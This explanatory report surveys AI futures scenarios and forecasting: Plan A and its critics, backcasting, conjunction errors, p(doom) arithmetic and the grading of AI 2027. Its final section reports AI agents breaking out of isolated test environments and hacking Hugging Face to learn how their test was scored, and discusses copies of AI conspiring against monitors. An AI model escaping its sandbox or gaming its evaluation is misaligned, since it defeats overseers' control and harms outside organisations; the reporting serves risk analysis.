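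Consistent numbers can still be wrong. RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace workers completely. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the second, which RAND treats as an upper bound. Added to ordinary growth of 2%, that would make the economy about 1.8 times as large after ten years, compared with 200 times in Plan A. Much of the difference probably depends on whether robots can build factories that build more robots without waiting for people.

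The employment figures are harder to reconcile. Rodriguez and Cox say that only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37. Hamamoto, who reread the scenario in October, says the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. They may be defining employment differently, or the team may have changed its numbers, since it was still making corrections in September. Anyone who quotes a document that is still being revised should say which version they used.

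The citizen's dividend replaces wages. Hamamoto says each American adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, after inflation, while people elsewhere get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. Alexander gives the American figures as $25,000 for 2033 and $1.6 million for 2035. Most people in the world live on less than $9,000 a year today, so Plan A might well pass a test based on median income. But by Hamamoto's figures, the American payment in 2035 would be about 110 times the foreign one. The team calls this a concession to political reality and doesn't claim it is fair.

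### Working back from the end

Larsen's team mostly asked what would happen next. In *backcasting*, which energy researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s, people start from the outcome they want and ask what must have happened just before it. For example, the outcome could be that in December 2036, the hospitals in ten countries can work for a month without their main AI supplier.

- To know that, the countries must have run a month-long drill in 2036.
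- Nobody would risk a month before trying a weekend, so there are shorter drills in 2035.
- By 2034 the hospitals have installed a backup system and trained their staff to use it.
- They choose a supplier in 2032, using money from the 2031 budget.
- Parliaments pass the law that requires all this in 2030.
- Somebody has to work out the cost and draft the law by 2028.

Working backwards puts the first job little more than a year away. An author working forwards might have had parliaments pass the law in 2033, after a frightening power cut, without noticing that this was too late to meet the goal. The weakness of backcasting is that each step is there because the ending needs it, so the author should also ask why anyone would take that step. Hospital managers, for instance, have little reason to pay for a backup they hope never to use, unless the law fines them for not having one.

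A *theory of victory* is much shorter. The term comes from military strategy, where it means an explanation of why a plan should defeat the opposition. Larsen's team sketched four alternatives to Plan A, and each plan has its own theory:

| Plan | Why it should work | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Neither country can hide enough chips to win a race, so both can afford to slow down | Inspectors find nearly all the chips |
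| B: fight China | Sabotage widens America's lead, which leaves time for safety work | Sabotage doesn't start a war |
| C: burn the lead | The leading American company spends its lead on safety | A few months are enough |
| D: race | Companies solve safety problems at nearly full speed | Alignment is fairly easy |
| S: shut it all down | The world stops until it is better prepared | The ban lasts long enough |

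A theory of victory helps readers find what they disagree about. For example, a reader who thinks alignment is easy has no reason to read 90 pages about inspecting Chinese data centres.

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran a worldbuilding contest that set the ending and asked entrants to write the path to it. The ending was a hopeful 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. Each team had to submit a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year, two stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to questions about how that world worked, and a piece in another medium, such as video or music.

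The timeline made it hard for teams to skip the difficult years, and the stories made them consider daily life as well as the economy. But because the rules required a world without war, a team could simply state that no war had happened without explaining how it was avoided. That explanation is the hardest part, and the one a government would most want. A ten-year version could keep the timeline and the stories but require each team to include an event that explains the absence of war.

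### Writing out what a policy would do

Hamamoto reports that Larsen's team wrote its proposal as a story because of a test it calls *scenario scrutiny*, which involves writing a detailed, plausible account of what happens after somebody adopts a policy. The team thinks most AI proposals fail this test or turn out messier than their supporters admitted.

We can try this on the slogan "keep a human in the loop". In this invented story, Spain passes a law in 2028 requiring a person to approve every decision AI makes about welfare benefits. The benefits agency has 200 officers and 400,000 decisions a month, so each decision gets about four minutes. By 2031 the AI is reviewing every claim every month, so there are 4 million decisions a month and officers have 25 seconds for each. An officer who agrees with the AI clicks once, but one who disagrees has to write a page explaining why. Officers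 agree 99.8% of the time. In 2033 a widow loses her pension by mistake, and a court finds that the officer who approved the decision obeyed the law. The agency then buys a second AI system to flag which cases its officers should read.

The slogan left out how long the person has, what consequences they face for disagreeing, who is responsible for a mistake and what happens when the number of decisions grows tenfold. A better law might have the officers examine a random 20,000 cases a month, with 84 minutes for each, and require the agency to look for the same error in all the others. That would probably protect more widows, but nobody would see 99.5% of the decisions, so the law would no longer fit the slogan.

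A critic did the same to Plan A in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. In the critic's story, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. Academics warn the American AI safety agency that the company's model seems smarter than it should be. The agency's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints about biased European models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency has talked to the Indian regulator, two American companies have copied the method. A month later, signs emerge that the method makes AI more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a war and a speech about the fish.

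The critic concludes that governments could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and that the companies most willing to bend the rules would get ahead. The story illustrates a real weakness, since reversibility depends on officials noticing better algorithms in time. Another commenter reports that Romeo Dean, one of the six authors, conceded on a podcast that most of the deterrence has to come from regulation, because transparency alone wouldn't discourage companies enough.

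### Dismantling the chip supply chain

The same critic would rather control physical objects. Governments willing to sign something as drastic as Plan A could also destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories, and disperse the engineers. If the deal then broke down, rebuilding everything and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years.

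A reply that seems to come from the team says this is "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but its main doubt is about hidden projects. A secret data centre with 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage when everybody else has far more, but it might be decisive in a world that has given up advanced computing. The critic answers that spies would probably find it and that chips wear out in about five years. The team has modelled such projects and doesn't think the answer is obvious.

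The choice depends largely on how long an agreement would last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for about three decades. If an AI treaty lasted only 15 years, a world that had spent those years using expert-level AI to work on alignment would be better off than one that had just waited. If it lasted a century, waiting looks better, and the critic hopes the great powers might by then be as friendly as France and Germany are now.

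*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt and acknowledges that this would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. Nate Soares, who also favours a halt, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks it might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to a shutdown.

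### Would anyone sign it?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that inspections can't settle which country stays ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

Another commenter on the announcement points out that the story treats "China" as one actor, although Xi Jinping and his circle might lose power from a deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich. One reply is that Xi and his circle would be in more danger if the United States reached superintelligence first. That reply is reasonable, but the problem in Washington is harder, because the story assumes that the president chooses well. The team expects the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly, but *A short summary of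 AI 2040* notes that it doesn't explain how anyone would overcome their opposition.

One argument for writing plans now is that they can be adopted later, when circumstances allow. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then will prevail. As a smaller step in the meantime, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures, which would be useful under several of the plans.

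A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asks why the American government doesn't just take over the AI companies. The reader argues that it has the legal powers, that the companies are unpopular, and that a candidate who promised a takeover would outflank one who promised a treaty. The page shows no reply from the team. In the scenario's Plan B, the government does merge the main American AI labs into a project under the president's control, but alongside sabotage against China. The scenario doesn't cover a case where the government both owns the labs and makes the deal. That might make the deal easier to verify, but it might also concentrate power much more.

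### If AI is slower, or the delay costs lives

Plan A could also fail because AI progress is slower than the team expects. *A short summary of AI 2040* calls for more discussion of this, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten warns that slowing AI down would then needlessly delay useful inventions. Alexander answers that if AI will produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters. But it could still matter, because governments might sign the deal before they found out. The dividend would also be hard to fund, since paying $45,000 to each of some 270 million adults costs about $12 trillion, or roughly 40% of current US GDP. A plan meant to survive slow progress would tie the payments to growth that has already happened, and give the training pause an end date unless governments voted to renew it.

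The opposite complaint is that a superintelligence in 2030 could save people who will otherwise die before 2040. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths, the same number expected from a 3.7-percentage-point rise in the chance of human extinction. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A and a 25% chance under an all-out race. If a takeover killed everyone, then by his estimates Plan A would prevent about 13 times as many expected deaths as the delay would cause. For somebody who puts the risk of takeover at 1%, the delay would cause far more deaths than it could prevent.

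The actual number should be lower than 300 million, because in the story, AI at the level of top human experts is already curing diseases in the mid-2030s. Alexander presents the choice as cancer cures in 2035 or an uncontrolled superintelligence in 2033. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure. They also haven't been asked whether they would accept a ten-year wait.

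## Putting probabilities on scenarios

Unlike Plan A, the Government Office for Science's 2026 report doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, because the office treats that question as outside the report's scope. A minister who reads the report therefore doesn't learn whether Slow Burn or Take-Off is more likely.

The office's reason is *deep uncertainty*, where nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes. A bookmaker can set odds on a horse race because the list of runners is complete, but nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could change Britain by 2030. The office argues that more data or calculation can't remove this kind of uncertainty. A probability could also do harm, because a busy official might skip the Take-Off scenario if it were labelled 5%.

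In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write that many planners think there are so many possible futures that people can judge them only by plausibility. Sarma and colleagues add that a probability alone often doesn't help with a decision. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new law would reduce it to 10% or only to 19%.

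Forecasters reply that governments have to set priorities anyway. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) objects that scenario planning "doesn't tell us which futures are more likely". Suppose Take-Off would cost Britain £100 billion, and a £50 million programme would reduce that loss by 1%, or £1 billion. The programme is worth paying for if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. An official who turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower, even without having estimated it.

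In 1973, when Henry Kissinger was running American foreign policy, he thought it would be useful to have "estimates of the relevant betting odds" for this sort of choice, according to Lawfare. The American government has traditionally relied on expert analysis, scenario exercises and war games instead.

There is good evidence that exact percentages make forecasts more accurate, at least over short periods. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) studied 888,328 forecasts about world politics and found that they became less accurate when rounded into broad categories, similar to the phrases intelligence analysts use. But most of those questions were resolved within about a year. There is no comparable record for ten-year forecasts about AI, so giving Take-Off a 37% chance by 2036 would be too precise.

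A rough range is often enough to make a decision. The £50 million programme is worth paying for whether the chance of Take-Off is 8% or 30%. More careful forecasting helps when the range includes 5%, because a better estimate could then change the decision.

### Eight steps at 80%

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. Because of this *conjunction rule*, detailed scenarios are less likely than they seem. To find the chance of a chain of events, an author multiplies the chances of the steps, judging each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

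Boaz Barak's chain from job losses to a first strike has eight events, and the whole chain is unlikely even if each event is likely once the earlier ones have happened. If each has an 80% chance at that point, which is generous, the chance of the first two is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance falls to 41% for the first four and 17% for all eight, the same as for the eight conditions for a good decade.

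Breaking a story into many steps can make almost anything look impossible if the author forgets that each step makes the next more likely. The chance that the US government ever bars all new models from general release might be only 10%, but it could rise to 80% after terrorists had used AI in a serious attack. An author who multiplied by 10% would get 2% for the whole chain instead of 17%. The 17% is the chance of Barak's story, not of a first strike, which could also follow a false alarm without any job losses or terrorists.

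Readers more often make the opposite mistake and find a story more believable as it gains detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiments on this *conjunction fallacy* in 1983. They described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

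Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Another experiment avoids this problem because each person saw only one version of the question. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that it and the United States would break off relations.

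The average answer (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The invasion was one more event that had to happen, but it also gave the analysts a reason for the break, so they rated the combination more than three times as likely.

AI scenarios can have the same effect. Someone who doubts that China or the United States would strike first may find it easier to believe after reading about the secret laboratories and the rumours. One remedy is to count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% did. An author can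 likewise ask how many of 100 possible versions of 2036 include a first strike, and in how many of those the strike followed a terrorist attack.

### When the chances add up to more than 100%

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how scenario exercises affect experts' probability estimates in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In one exercise, he asked specialists and well-informed outsiders to estimate the chances of broad outcomes for Canada, such as the country holding together or breaking up through Quebec's secession. He then had them consider detailed stories of how each outcome could come about and estimate the chances again.

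After people considered the stories, their probabilities for the separate futures added up to more than 100%. This happened most among the people Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were usually his better forecasters. The "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, changed their estimates less. Tetlock found much the same in an exercise about Japan. Considering more stories also tended to make forecasts less accurate, because people assigned higher probabilities to dramatic changes that didn't happen.

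The finding about accuracy should be treated with some caution, because Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%, and it was reasonable to take a break-up seriously. But giving mutually exclusive futures probabilities that add up to 150% is a mistake whatever happens later.

Totals above 100% are sometimes correct, because scenarios can overlap. Imagine an author who gives mass unemployment by 2036 a 60% chance and a major terrorist attack using AI a 50% chance. These add up to 110%, but both could happen. If the chance of both is 35%, the author can divide the possibilities into four that don't overlap:

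- unemployment without an attack, 25%
- an attack without unemployment, 15%
- both, 35%
- neither, 25%

The British scenarios overlap by design. The office expects the real future to combine parts of all five, or to move from one to another. To divide 100% probability among them, a forecaster would need a rule, such as choosing the scenario closest to conditions in December 2030, and a sixth option for a future that resembles none of the five.

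Say an official applies this rule and gives the five scenarios 30%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 20%, plus 20% for "none of these". These add up to 160%. Dividing each number by 1.6 brings the total down to 100% and lowers Take-Off from 20% to 12.5%. This is quick, but it shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, even though the official may have overestimated the most vivid scenario the most.

Starting with 100% and dividing it up works better. The official could first decide how likely AI progress is to slow, continue or take off, then split each share among the scenarios in that group and "none of these". A vivid scenario can then gain probability only if another option loses some.

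In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argue that governments should keep using scenarios but reconcile them with probability forecasts. Agachi and colleagues set out a procedure for doing this. Planners write scenarios as usual, then identify the forces behind each one and the signs that those forces are growing stronger. They turn the most informative signs into precise questions for forecasters and use the answers to revise the scenarios. Forecasters assign probabilities only to single events, such as a new law, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a whole scenario.

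### A ten-year risk and an eventual risk

In June 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he saw a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, assuming companies work on safety about as much as they do now. If companies did only the safety work that ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, his estimate would be 50%.

If those first AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. For example, the AIs might serve a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war might break out on the way to superintelligence.

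Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 have AIs that want to eliminate humanity. The 30% applies to the other 80, which adds 24, so 44 worlds end badly and 56 don't. The "if" makes 44% a better reading than 50%, which comes from taking "additional" to mean that the 30 should be added to the 20.

That calculation assumes that AI eventually passes the point of no return, and that AIs that want to eliminate humanity then succeed. It also counts every world without a permanent loss as good, which is a low standard. Alexander gives only a 40% chance that 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, and a 20% chance that it will also look like utopia to us. So in at least 16 of the 56 "good" worlds, people in 2100 wouldn't think they were living in a utopia.

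None of these risks has a deadline. To find out how much of the risk falls before the end of 2036, we need his dates. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return follows within three years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the result is:

| AGI arrives | Chance | Average years left before the end of 2036 | Chance that the point of no return follows in time | Chance of both |
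|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 9 | 46% | 11.6% |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 5.5 | 34% | 8.5% |
| 2035–2036 | 4.5% | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| After 2036 | 45.5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 20.5% |

The chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%. Multiplying this by Alexander's 20% gives a 4% chance that, by then, nobody can stop AIs that want to eliminate humanity. Multiplying it by 44% gives a 9% chance of passing the point in this decade and suffering any of the permanent losses, then or later. These results are calculated from Alexander's numbers, and he has not made these forecasts himself.

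The same beliefs thus give a 44% risk with no deadline and about a 9% risk for this decade. A newspaper could report either as Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI goes permanently wrong. It could also report 20%, his figure for "p(doom)", the common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The 9% could easily be too low. The table uses the same gap after AGI whether AGI comes early or late, but AI that improves itself could both bring AGI early and shorten the gap. If the earliest arrivals always had the shortest gaps, the chance of passing the point by 2036 would be about 36%, and the 9% would rise to 16%. Early AI might also be more dangerous, because companies would have had less time to make it safe. Alexander thinks a good safety team with years to work could lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a rushed, mediocre one.

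His dates assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. Yet he puts a 40% chance on the United States and China agreeing to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He considers whether this should lower his 20% estimate to 12%, but mostly leaves it unchanged because a pause would mainly postpone the danger, and p(doom) calculations "don't give points for delay".

Delay lowers a ten-year risk estimate even if the eventual risk stays the same. For example, a 20-year pause that began in 2030 and held would remove most of the remaining risk of passing the point of no return by 2036. But a pause would have its own dangers. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline.

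### What event, by when and on what condition?

Public estimates of the risk from AI are hard to compare until each has an event, a date and a condition.

| Who | Figure | Event | Date | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 0% | The world ends | 2030 | None |
| Scott Alexander | 20% | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | None | Companies keep up their current safety efforts |
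| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | 28% | AI takes over | None | Governments follow Plan A |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | 75% | AI takes over | None | There is an all-out race |

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger as saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which gives a minimum but no maximum. MyJoyOnline's *Anthropic safety researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* adds that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried that AI might soon be able to improve itself. His figure presumably already allows for the chance that AI won't be able to do this. If researchers found in 2030 that self-improvement didn't work, he would have good reason to lower his estimate.

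For the period to the end of 2036, Hubinger's estimate of 10% is higher than Alexander's, because Alexander's 20% is for a longer period and his numbers imply only about 4% by then. Alexander's figure for extinction from all causes would be a little higher, since he counts engineered plagues and nuclear war in his other 30%. Hubinger's estimate of the eventual risk must be at least 10% and is probably higher, because AI could still kill everyone after 2036.

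Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said AI developers believe that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave a date but no probability. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, replied that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and put the chance at 0%. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says there's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030* reports a broader claim, that AI poses no extinction risk at all. Huang may well believe that, but his 0% estimate was for 2030.

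Financial Express sets Hubinger's estimate beside Huang's. Both could be right, despite seeming directly opposed, if all of Hubinger's risk fell between 2031 and 2036. The gap between Huang and Alexander is also small for 2030, since the same arithmetic as before gives about a 1.5% chance that AIs that want to eliminate humanity will have passed the point of no return by the end of that year.

Taken literally, though, a probability of zero means that no evidence could change Huang's mind. He probably meant that the risk was too small to worry about. CBS News points out that Nvidia has a large stake in the debate because it sells the chips that AI runs on. Huang could still be right, but that stake is a reason to ask for his evidence.

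The range from Lifland's team is wide because it covers two policies. His figures are for an AI takeover, which might leave people alive, so they aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's. If an all-out race were the only alternative to Plan A, combining his figures with the 5–20% chance that the team gives Plan A would put the overall risk of a takeover between 66% and 73%. The real alternatives include slower and partial plans, so Lifland's own overall figure may well be lower.

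For a government, the most useful number here is the 47-point difference between Plan A and a race. It is an estimate of how much a decision would change the risk, unlike the bare 20% that Sarma and colleagues complain about. A minister who thinks both of Lifland's figures are far too high can still ask whether Plan A would reduce the risk enough to justify adopting it.

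## Checking scenarios against events

A detailed scenario is easier to check than a single probability because it contains dozens of dated claims about events before its ending. Some of the best-known AI scenarios are old enough that many of their dates have passed.

### How to grade a scenario

A grader starts by listing every claim that an outsider could check, in the author's own words and with its date. It helps to do this before looking up what happened, because claims that failed are easy to overlook afterwards.

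Numerical predictions need to be graded differently from descriptions. In AI 2027, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the story came out. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), OpenAI was worth $300 billion at the time of publication and $500 billion that October. A grader who only marks claims true or false would mark this one false, even though the rise did happen, in about six months instead of two, or at roughly a third of the predicted speed. That pace is more useful than the word "false" to someone deciding whether to believe the next chapter.

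A description such as "AI agents are impressive but unreliable" has no pace to measure, so the grader marks it right, partly right or wrong. The grader should also record how hard the outcome was to predict, because otherwise an author could score well by predicting only what everyone already expected.

A list of claims can't include anything the author never thought of. To find these gaps, the grader can write down the ten biggest developments of the period and count how many appear in the scenario.

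### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story covering each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its predictions for the first three years.

| Grade | Claims for 2022 | Claims for 2023 | Claims for 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
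| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as expected when each year of a scenario builds on the last. The evaluation lists totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong claims, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.

The evaluator also rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. One of the most impressive claims was that AI companies' revenue would cover training costs within a year or so. The worst misses were the predictions that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that many new factories would ease the chip shortage. Claims about technology generally did better than claims about society.

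This grading was rough, since it took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The evaluator reports an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, but the scores in the table average 1.34. The grading also wasn't fully independent, because the evaluator changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Using OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the predictions didn't help. Its scores differed from the human's by 0.75 on average, on a scale of only 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction for 2030 as if that year had already passed.

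Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's whole story with him, including its last two years. Kokotajlo had written that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger and more about having them work for longer in "bureaucracies", which are close to what people now call agent frameworks. He also predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He expected companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, maths and web research. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots, and now puts the number in the billions.

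His largest miss was predicting that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological camps. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that the effect might be as big as he had said without anyone realising it. A claim that could come true unnoticed can't be checked, so a grader should leave it unscored. He also said that, although chatbots in his story learn to talk about their own feelings, he hadn't foreseen that people would post those conversations online, where they would become training data for later chatbots.

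Collier asked how much this record should make people believe AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," Kokotajlo said, because the later story depends on getting more technological leaps right. Some of the earlier story's success may also be luck, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers now remember the story that came closest. Kokotajlo says he was lucky with the exact years.

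### AI 2027 at 65% of its speed

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. It found that most of the descriptions were accurate, but that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
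| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The team averaged within each category first so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gives 58–66%. That was a reasonable choice, and it lowered the score of the team's own scenario.

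METR's time horizon for coding was harder to grade because the team had published a graph with an error. Progress was 66% as fast as on the published graph, but 104% as fast as on a central path from the underlying model. The higher figure helps evaluate the model, but the lower one is a better guide to how far to trust a published scenario.

Some descriptions were also hard to score. In the story, 2025 brings no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except when users provoke them. In the summer of 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own. The team lists this as a potential counterexample without deciding whether it is one.

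In the story, the rapid climb to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the climb to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from removing old predictions, including the very inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. It also named several misses. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. OpenAI and Anthropic were not secure against their own agents. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, and the team wondered whether it should have chosen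 a better measure. Perhaps it should have, but a grader who replaces a measure after a miss ought to report the results for both measures.

By November the team thought that the effect of AI on AI research was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They calculate that this puts the effect five months ahead of the scenario.

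Ramez Naam, an outside critic, reads the evidence quite differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looks at data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI and finds that the systems can handle much shorter tasks in real research than AI 2027 implies, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October. Both findings could be true, since AI might speed up a company's research by doing thousands of short tasks even if it can't finish a long one alone. The findings also concern different companies, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

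Naam's criticism is valuable partly because much of the other grading comes from people close to the scenario. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says in *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader could take the 2021 story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Sarma and colleagues recommend that several independent institutions test influential forecasts against outcomes, as already happens in climate modelling.

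### Too high, too low

Experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, sometimes in the same survey. At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast the year's progress. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analyses the results. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by December, but it reached only 81%. AI companies, however, earned about twice the revenue respondents had forecast. Whether AI appeared to be ahead of or behind schedule therefore depended on which measure was checked.

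Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave on average a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. One surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, but it should make people less certain about the superforecasters' very low estimates of AI risk.

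The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. Neither figure is strong evidence about forecasting skill, because the forecasts had no probabilities attached and some were presumably harder than others.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a better design. In each of five areas, such as maths and video, it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing one specific task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If the percentages are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. If it manages all ten, the percentages were too low.

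Dates for general AI have moved both ways too. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates shifted from about 50 years away to about five years away in 2025, or roughly 2030. By July 2026, the site's list of questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. None of these forecasts has been proved wrong yet, because general AI as Metaculus defines it hasn't arrived. But a government that had planned around 2030 would still have had to change its plans.

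### July to December 2026

The last six months have tested several of the scenarios in earlier sections.

| Event | What it favours | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break out of test environments and hack outside organisations | Scenarios with weak security, such as AI 2027 and the British Take-Off | Whether companies learn from small failures |
| OpenAI pauses training | Scenarios in which a scare slows companies down | Whether a pause would last |
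| The US and China agree to hold talks on AI | Plan A, slightly | Whether either would admit inspectors |
| AI companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Almost nothing | Whether anyone can overrule the companies |
| Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to four more countries | Plan B, "fight China" | Whether inspections would work |
| An AI system helps prove a famous mathematical conjecture | Rapid progress | Who benefits from it |

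Almost everybody could find support for their views in the July breakouts. METR investigated the attack on the AI company Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had taken part, apparently to find out how their test was scored. That fits Boaz Barak's view that today's AI fails in a bounded way, by cheating at its task, but it fits badly with his hope that copies of a system can monitor one another without conspiring. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, could argue that the agents revealed a dangerous habit while they could still do little harm.

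The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The pause tested the claim that no company will stop while its rivals are close behind. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. A break of at most a few months, on the company's own terms, doesn't show whether it would stop for a year if safety required it.

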